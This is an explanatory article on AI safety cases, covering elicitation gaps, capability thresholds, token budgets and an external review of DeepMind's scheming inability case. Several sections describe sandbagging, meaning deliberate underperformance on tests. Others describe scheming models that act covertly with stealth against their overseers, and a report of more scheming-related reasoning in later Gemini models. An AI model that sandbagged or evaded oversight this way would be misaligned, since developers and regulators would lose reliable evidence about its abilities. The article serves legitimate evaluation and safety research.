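# How AI safety cases depend on assumed capability and elicitation

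## Safety cases, capability and elicitation

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, usually before deciding whether to build, license or operate something. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have adopted them for large general-purpose models. Many of these newer cases depend on how capable the model is and how hard testers tried to bring out that capability, neither of which anyone can observe directly. An error in either can invalidate the conclusion even when every written step of the argument is sound.

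The most quoted definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites it as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, expert reports, attempts by outsiders to make the system misbehave) supports the smallest of those claims. The overall conclusion is called the top claim.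 Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true, and they presume the system is unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise.

### From reactors to language models

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a company could follow every rule without assessing its system as a whole. The safety case made the company responsible for explaining why its system was safe. Defence, aerospace and, later, makers of self-driving cars adopted it too. Practitioners mostly think it works, though there is little empirical evidence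 either way, and critics have long complained that it can produce false assurance.

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues extended safety cases to advanced AI. Their paper, *Safety Cases*, proposed a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases. AISI started a research programme on them the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of the idea into their safety policies.

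Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four families. The discussion below mostly concerns one of them, the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Their example is a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant and cannot walk. The other three families rely on restraints around the model, its good behaviour, and the word of a trusted AI adviser. Both papers predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments, since these require only that the developer test the model and find that it lacks the capability.

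Feakins and colleagues object to this. They point out that in aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test aircraft not crashing is one piece of evidence among many. On their reading, the AI literature relies on the equivalent of a test flight, in which the developer looks for dangerous abilities before release and finds none. The value of such a search depends on what a test can establish about a model.

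### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help criminals break into company networks. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The testers cannot let the model attack real companies, so they build 100 practice networks and have it try to break into each one. Each attempt is a proxy task, which stands in for a step of the real harmful activity. The model gets into 20 of the networks. This score is the only one of the four quantities that anybody observes.

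Then someone notices that the test software was cutting off the end of longer instructions. With the bug fixed, the same model gets into 35 networks. It could have done so all along, so 35 is a better estimate of the capability the model has. After release, a criminal group writes better attack tools for the model, lets it work ten times as long on each network, and gets into 60, which is the capability an outside user could reach. The harm that could follow is a separate quantity, measured in companies robbed. It depends on how many such groups exist, how well companies defend themselves, and whether the practice networks resembled real ones.

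Any of these can change while others stay the same. A security update that fixes a common vulnerability reduces the harm the model could do without changing its score on the old exercises. A tool that a hobbyist publishes a year after the model's release lets outsiders get more out of the model without changing the model itself.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published an example protocol for such tests that separates the quantities in much the same way. The developer measures a score, adjusts it upward for what further elicitation or training could add, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. The threshold is based on a judgement about how likely a model of a given ability is to cause a catastrophe, and on a decision about how much of that risk to accept.

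The line between what a model can do and what someone could get it to do is blurry. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) denies that the line exists, arguing that capability is elicited and not intrinsic. The dispute matters little for misuse by people, because the developer has to worry about any ability that outsiders can elicit. It matters more when the worry is a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

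### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability in a test. Testers can reword the prompt or improve the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of its steps. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, or allow it more test-time compute, the computation it may use while working on a task. Test-time compute is usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

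Under METR's guidelines on elicitation (2024), testers read the record of each failed run and ask why it failed. Some failures are spurious. For example, the model may have refused on ethical grounds, submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of its token budget left, or never received the whole task because of a bug like the one above. A little fine-tuning or a software fix removes these failures, so testers should fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other failures are "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. Testers should make a good-faith effort to reduce these using a separate set of practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures. A third kind has a fix that helps on one task but hurts on another. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not checked by experiment whether failures fall into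 these groups.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test showed and the capability that could be reached with more effort. In the break-in example it is 40 networks before the bug fix and 25 after. The difficulty is that nobody knows the gap's size at the time of testing. METR (2024), in a companion report on later enhancements, suggested adding a safety margin for it. The report named two possible sources of the extra capability, which are the developer's own continuing work before the next round of tests and malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if they steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

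Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines sufficient elicitation as what a motivated bad actor would carry out, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount remains an open question. The standard in METR's protocol is whether another team could rapidly and predictably do better. Neither standard gives a number, so readers need to know what the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this information, a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration.

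The word "elicitation" is also used in different ways. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines it as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in deployment, so a procedure only counts as elicitation if it succeeds. It is safer to use the word for the attempt to bring out a model's full capability, and to require the developer to show that the attempt succeeded.

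### Thresholds and time horizons

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Any sensible threshold is based on a risk model, a description (sometimes numerical) of the steps by which a capability leads to harm. In the break-in example, the developer might decide that a model able to enter 50 of the 100 practice networks would noticeably increase real crime, and set the threshold there.

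The time horizon is the usual measure of how well a model can work autonomously, completing long tasks without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it in its current form. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against reading it as the time a model can run unattended. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded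 at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026), in a note on their limitations, gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, so a reported horizon of four hours could be anywhere from two to eight. It also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but in May it still warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

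In its 2024 protocol, METR suggested, as a very conservative starting point, that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. That threshold is of little use for today's leading models, whose horizons are at or near the 16-hour limit of current measurement. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because METR calculated the horizon with a different formula in 2024.

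### Why a failed test proves so little

When a model breaks into a practice network, it has shown that it can, unless it made a lucky guess or had memorised the solution. A failure shows only that one combination of prompt, tools and compute did not work, and there are indefinitely many others. This is why a score is commonly described as a lower bound on capability.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from security testing. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When a later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The model is long out of date and few gaps are this wide, but an inability argument based on the 5% result would have been wrong even though the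 model had not changed.

An inability argument needs an upper bound on capability. Let $S$ be the test score, $R$ the capability an outside user could reach, and $T$ the threshold. The developer has to show that $R < T$, but the test shows only that $S < T$. Since $R$ is the score plus the elicitation gap, the developer must also show that the gap is smaller than $T - S$. In the break-in example, with the bug fixed, the score is 35 and the threshold is 50, so the gap would have to be less than 15. It was actually 25. Under METR's protocol, developers rerun the tasks until they are 95% confident that the model falls below the threshold. That is good advice for handling chance variation in $S$, but it does not bound the elicitation gap, because repeated runs with the same poor scaffold would reproduce the same low score.

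A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an evaluator cannot always detect this, because it can grade only the distinctions it can perceive. A model that perceives all of those and more can answer exactly as a weaker model would, whereas a weaker model cannot fake distinctions it does not draw. Passing a test therefore establishes only a minimum level of ability, and a safety case that argues inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model was cooperating. The proof concerns perfect imitation by a model that knows how its evaluator perceives, so it shows that such imitation is possible but not how often it happens.

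Testers may still be able to set upper bounds on capability. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise pessimistic, allow that for misuse the testers need only outdo the attackers. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Redwood Research argues similarly that a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it stands in for. But these are assumptions about testers and attackers, and test scores don't measure them. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to state such assumptions openly and defend them.

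### Two ways to check a conclusion

Sensitivity analysis shows how much uncertainty about an assessment's inputs matters by changing those inputs and seeing how much the conclusion changes. For example, someone who guesses that a shelf will carry 30 kilograms of books could also work out whether it would hold 25, 40 or 60.

Back-calculation starts from the acceptable result and solves for the input value that would just meet it. For the shelf, one decides how far the board may sag and works out the load that would bend it that far, say 50 kilograms.

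The margin is the 20 kilograms between the guess and that limit. If the screws tear out of the wall at 51, the shelf also has a cliff edge, a point at which a small change in an input produces a large change in the outcome. A margin of 20 kilograms is plenty if the guess came from weighing all the books, but perhaps not if half of them were still in boxes.

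## Where capability and elicitation enter an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out in detail how a developer could argue that its model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The paper, by researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents the template as a proof of concept for a hypothetical model. It is still useful for finding hidden assumptions, because developers make roughly the same argument, usually without writing it down, whenever they release a model based on its test results.

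The argument starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower ones. The argument ends with claims that anyone holding the test records can check, such as that the model scored no higher than a junior security worker on a set of exercises. Each time the developer breaks down a broad claim, the argument needs a side-claim that the narrower claims cover it. These side-claims rest largely on judgement, and they contain most of the assumptions about capability and elicitation.

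Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, list four assumptions behind any inability argument that relies on capability tests:

- The developer has identified every capability that could lead to harm in the given setting.
- The tests cover all of those capabilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
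- The tasks are realistic enough for performance in the tests to predict performance in deployment.
- Elicitation brought the model close to its ceiling, or the developer knows how to extrapolate from the score to the ceiling.

They consider all four hard to satisfy and expect the gap between tests and deployment to grow as models do more complex work.

### Risk models

In the cyber template, the developer first divides the risk into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. This attacker is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The AI model provides "uplift" if it lets the attacker work as effectively as someone in a higher tier. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice,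 who has one to three years of professional experience.

Developers need not test every risk model, but Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the easiest ones. They reason that an AI model too weak to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for AI models as for people. GPT-5's mixed results on tasks that take people a similar amount of time give some reason to doubt this assumption. If the order differs, an AI model could fail every easy test and still help substantially with a harder attack that developers did not test.

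The definition of uplift also leaves out increases in the scale of attacks. A criminal who uses the model to attack a hundred companies instead of one does a lot more harm without moving up a tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that future versions may also need to cover attacks that a model carries out on its own.

A developer cannot test a model against kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so under the template the developer watches for new attacks after release, revises the safety case when one appears, and takes the model offline if necessary. This part of the argument depends on how fast the developer can react, not on the model's capability. If the harm arrives faster than the monitoring can catch it, or if the developer has already published the model's weights, the argument fails however well the model was tested. Feakins and colleagues also object to the structure,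 because the template attaches evidence of monitoring directly to the claim that novel attacks pose no risk, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

Even with a complete list of risk models, the developer would have to judge how much harm each one could cause. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. If the developer misjudges the harm, it will test for the wrong thing, and better elicitation cannot correct that error.

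### Proxy tasks and their thresholds

Next, the developer chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. The template uses two sets of "capture the flag" exercises, one for finding software flaws and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of characters from a target system. A computer can grade the result instantly by checking the string.

The assumption is that a model that does badly on these exercises would also be of little help in a real attack. This could be false in several ways. The exercises might require skills that an attacker doesn't need, so that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the danger, or they might omit a skill that an attacker does need. The model might also be mediocre at both finding and exploiting flaws but more useful than either score suggests when an attacker combines the two. Goemans and colleagues list this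 last possibility as a defeater. Another defeater they list is that a company that wants to release its model has a commercial reason to pick tasks on which the model does poorly, and they suggest that outsiders check the selection.

To set a threshold for interpreting the model's score, the developer has to estimate how well a non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same exercises with only an internet search to help them. Goemans and colleagues prefer experiments to expert guesses for this, but warn that volunteers in a study may not be as motivated as real attackers. Unmotivated apprentices would set the threshold too low, which errs on the side of caution. But in a study of how much the model helps novices, low motivation would make the model look less useful than it would be to a determined criminal.

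In the earlier break-in example, the corrected score was 35 networks and the threshold was 50. If a model that can enter 30 networks would already increase real crime, the threshold should be 30, and the model exceeds it. Testers could elicit the model's capability perfectly and still not notice. A threshold that is 20 too high weakens the argument as much as an elicitation gap of 20, but only better evidence about people and crime would reveal the threshold error.

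### Evaluation settings and elicitation

After choosing the tasks, the developer decides how the model will attempt them. The model can work alone as an agent, work as an agent with hints from a person, or assist human volunteers through a chat window. The developer assumes that the chosen settings cover the ways an attacker would use the model. A study that used only a chat window would miss an attacker who builds an agent more capable than the attacker working with the chatbot.

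The template then includes an explicit claim that the testers did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues split this claim into two parts, one about ordinary shortfalls in effort, which they call prosaic under-elicitation, and one about sandbagging. They assume, without giving evidence, that these are the only causes of under-elicitation. A separate check on the reliability of the results covers bugs in the test software, such as the truncated instructions in the break-in example.

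The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker in the risk model. Testers may need only limited elicitation to represent an unsophisticated attacker. To represent a sophisticated one, they should use the best known methods, including tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. If they stop too early, the score understates what the attacker could get from the model.

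This standard fits badly with the shortcut of testing only the easiest risk models. Those risk models tend to involve the weakest attackers, for whom light elicitation is adequate. But the developer also wants to conclude that the AI model wouldn't greatly help stronger attackers, who would elicit more from it. A model that fails easy tasks under light elicitation might still succeed at hard tasks under heavy elicitation. To use the shortcut safely, a developer would have to elicit the model as the strongest attacker would, even when testing it on the weakest attacker's tasks.

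Some attackers may still be ahead of the testers. Goemans and colleagues point out that people who discover better techniques may keep them secret, and that a government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen. For both cases, they propose a "sufficiently conservative" capability threshold, low enough that the model would not become dangerous if outsiders improved somewhat on the testers' elicitation. The template therefore relies on a margin to cover unknown elicitation, but it contains no method for working out how large that margin should be.

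In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models available then were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and that sandbagging mattered less in a case about human misuse. They proposed supervised fine-tuning as evidence against it, along with a check that capabilities were growing smoothly from one model to the next. Those models are now about two years old, so a developer could not simply copy the judgement about their capability into a new case.

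### From the results to the top claim

Once the developer has the test results, it argues from them back up to the top claim. The model scored below the threshold, so it cannot do the proxy tasks well enough. It therefore cannot give the attacker uplift, and so it poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks. Each step relies on its side-claim. If a side-claim is false, the test score is still correct and the top claim may still be true, but the safety case no longer gives a reason to believe the top claim.

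A missed risk model, an irrelevant task, an overly high threshold and weak elicitation all make the model look safer than it is, so there is little reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The template cannot express partial doubt about any of them, because its claims are either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign a probability to each claim and carry it through to the top-level claim.

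In a post accompanying its paper *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute recommends the argument only for models with low enough capabilities. As test results approach the threshold, it writes, "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease". Part of the reason is that the margin for error shrinks. If a test underestimates a model's score by 20 points, the conclusion still holds for a model that scores 5 against a threshold of 50, but not for one that scores 40. The institute also expects it to become harder to tell whether the tests represent the dangerous capability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging. A developer whose models improve with each release will therefore have less margin to cover more uncertainty.

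For more capable models, the institute also argues from safeguards, so the safety case relies less on inability but still needs it. For example, a developer who uses safeguards against human misuse still has to argue that the model is not capable of causing harm intentionally, and that claim depends on capability and elicitation.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case covers use of the model inside the company and concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals.

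The logic is short. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two capabilities together to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, along with the ability to act on that knowledge. DeepMind then argues from test results that the model lacks at least one of the two. If $H$ stands for severe harm, $A$ for sufficient stealth and $B$ for sufficient situational awareness, the argument is

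$$H \Rightarrow (A \land B), \qquad \neg A \lor \neg B, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The argument is valid, so any error must be in the premises. The second premise has some redundancy, because DeepMind offers test results against both capabilities and needs only one to be absent. But this redundancy is worth less than it appears, because both sets of results rely on the same method of proxy tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the DeepMind case, includes this shared reliance among its defeaters. If the testers under-elicited the model for one capability, they probably did so for the other.

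The first premise determines which capabilities matter and at what level, as risk models do in the cyber template. DeepMind sets the level at that of the most skilled humans by analogy with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to succeed. The capability threshold therefore depends on the quality of the oversight. If the company supervised the model less closely than its staff, a lower level of stealth would be dangerous, so the threshold would fall even if the model and its scores stayed the same.

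Barrett and colleagues found the analogy plausible but thinly supported, and looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth. The examples are evidence against the broad wording of DeepMind's top claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower argument about scheming, because both were accidents. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

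### The external review

The review, published in April 2026, took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases that aims to justify a conclusion so well that no credible remaining doubt could change it. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped devise the method. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, wrote their own description of the system, looked for ways harm could occur, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

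The reviewers praised the case's clear argument and thoughtful tests, DeepMind's decision to make the tests public, and a top claim that avoids the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals. They also considered DeepMind unusually open about possible defeaters compared with other public justifications for deploying a model. They attributed the gaps in the case to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

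The reviewers weighed each result by how much more likely it would be if the claim it supports were true than if it were false. They then graded each claim on a five-point scale from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation, and no claim in the table received the top grade.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the capability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
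| The model lacks the capability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The support thus weakens between the second row and the third. A model without the capability would fail the tests, but so might a model that had it but used tools badly, or one that would show it only with the memory and software available in deployment. The eleven tests of situational awareness provide less support than eleven distinct tests would, because nine are variations on one pattern. The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. For stealth, the comparison with people is shaky. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes the human baselines as noisy and reports that the comparison reverses on two of the five tasks.

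These grades are judgements that the reviewers treat with some caution, and they are less informative than the specific problems the reviewers found. The reviewers did not publish numerical estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. The two team members who weighed the evidence found this valuable for making them examine it from different angles, but said the outputs were not directly useful.

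DeepMind did not define the boundaries of the system. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the language model with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, with eleven components, and in their reading DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. This is also an elicitation problem, because staff who use the model with better tools and more accumulated context than the testers gave it may bring out capabilities that the tests did not. "Internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and the possible harm differs enormously between the two.

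The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, by the model. DeepMind listed sandbagging as a possible defeater but, according to the reviewers, applied no countermeasure and presented no sensitivity analysis. This omission is especially serious in a safety case about situational awareness, because a model with even modest strategic awareness might have both the ability and a reason to do badly on tests for it. Trusting a low score therefore means assuming part of what the score should prove. Balesni and colleagues had already described three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging: show that it is unable to, monitor it for signs of the intention, or take active steps to prevent it. They add that a developer cannot use the first when testing for the capabilities that sandbagging requires, so DeepMind would have needed one of the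 other two.

DeepMind also extended its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this period to any measurable condition. Barrett and colleagues object that the company is meanwhile working to improve some of the abilities the model must lack for the case to hold, since an assistant that understands its situation is a better assistant. They want developers to state in advance which events would invalidate the case, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* later reported notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, which supports their concern about successors, at least in general terms.

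How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the case may have been exploratory research. If so, it largely succeeded, because outsiders could find its weak points. But it would need much better evidence that the test results carry over to actual use if it were the main justification for deploying a model that might cause severe harm.

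DeepMind had limited involvement in the review, clarifying the intended top claim before the project started and having the chance to comment on a draft near the end. Its policy on these capabilities has since changed, though the change was not published as a response to the review. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, treated misalignment thresholds as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. That version has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model at such a level could cause significant but not severe harm, and reaching it triggers a risk assessment and proportionate mitigation.

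*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reworks the case to rely mostly on control mechanisms and other safeguards around the model. The paper argues that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone but do less damage to a case that has other support. It even says there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether.

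## How the compute budget and the scoring rule change measured capability

Testers who suspect they have under-elicited a model can start by giving it more test-time compute: they raise the token budget, keep the model and tasks the same, and see whether the score goes up. AISI did this on a range of tasks in 2026, and on hacking exercises the scores were still rising at the largest budget it tried. A developer who reports a score from a small budget has therefore left part of the elicitation gap unmeasured, often to save a few dollars per attempt.

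### One long attempt or several short ones

A model can use extra tokens serially, in one long attempt where it can explore, notice its mistakes and try something else. It can also use them in parallel, in several shorter attempts that each start from scratch, where a single success is enough.

Suppose a model has a hypothetical 5% chance of breaking into a practice network in one attempt of a million tokens. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, so 20 attempts give about 64%. If another network takes at least ten million tokens of work to enter, no number of one-million-token attempts will succeed, but a single attempt of 20 million tokens might. Both strategies use 20 million tokens, and the better one depends on the task.

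Either way, the score depends on how much the testers let the model spend. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore describe capability as a curve. For each attempt $i$, they record the final score $s_i$ and the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ the model had used when it first reached that score. The attempt counts as zero before that point and as $s_i$ afterwards. The curve is the average over all $N$ attempts:

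$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t).$$

An ordinary benchmark score is the height of this curve at one budget $t$. If the curve is still rising there, the score is only a lower bound on what the same model would do with more tokens. An inability argument requires the height at the budget an attacker could use, which may be much larger than $t$.

Estimating the whole curve from one set of long attempts is convenient but not quite the same as testing at each budget separately. A METR note on capability metrics points out that a worker who expects to have a week plans differently from one who expects a day. It recommends telling agents their budget and scoring rule in advance, though it says nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

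### How much the budget mattered

Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results in cyber tests, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

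AISI illustrates the danger of testing with too few tokens with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. Attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The "technical non-expert" in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template has up to $1,000 to spend, so a test capped at two million tokens would underestimate even that attacker.

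McFadyen and colleagues then looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one, the software reported whether the submitted answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Models could resubmit up to 999 times. The table gives the average gain from the usual published budget to the largest one tested.

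| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
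| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from the top of the usual token range. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, gives a gain of about 25% on those benchmarks because it starts from one million tokens. Software testers had already raised their budgets and gained most of the benefit.

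For cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's existing results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises. At the 50-million-token limit, all ten were still gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in budget, the paper's criterion for continued improvement. Newer models solved harder exercises, succeeded more consistently on the ones they could solve, and needed fewer tokens for them. On most benchmarks, the newer models also gained more from large budgets. A developer who keeps last year's token limit to keep scores comparable may therefore miss more of each new model's capability. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposes updating companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high compute.

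### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber exercises. If $h$ is the human time and $C$ the tokens needed, the fitted relationship is a power law,

$$C \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

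Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. Under a fixed cap, a model can make a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones, which usually matter most for a safety case. For example, The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

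The token budget has a large effect on measured time horizons. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber exercises from roughly 2 hours to 14. A developer whose threshold fell between those two figures would reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the budget. The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would be enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

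Running out of tokens cannot be the only reason that models failed the longer exercises. If it were, a budget 20 times larger should allow tasks 20 to about 70 times longer, according to the fitted relationship, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the relationship describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, whereas the horizon requires success 80% of the time. Still, it suggests that long tasks remain difficult in large part even with a larger budget.

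AISI has tested the relationship between task length and token use only in software and cybersecurity, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. Its rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. These figures are useful only as orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. With $\alpha$ at most 1, an hour-long task should need no more than 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task.

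The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for cyber tasks, AISI's jump from 2 hours to 14 is in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

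One remedy is to let the budget grow with the task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending on AI systems rises. Models may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. A single cap for all tasks doesn't account for this distinction, and can be too high for a ten-minute exercise and too low for a 20-hour one.

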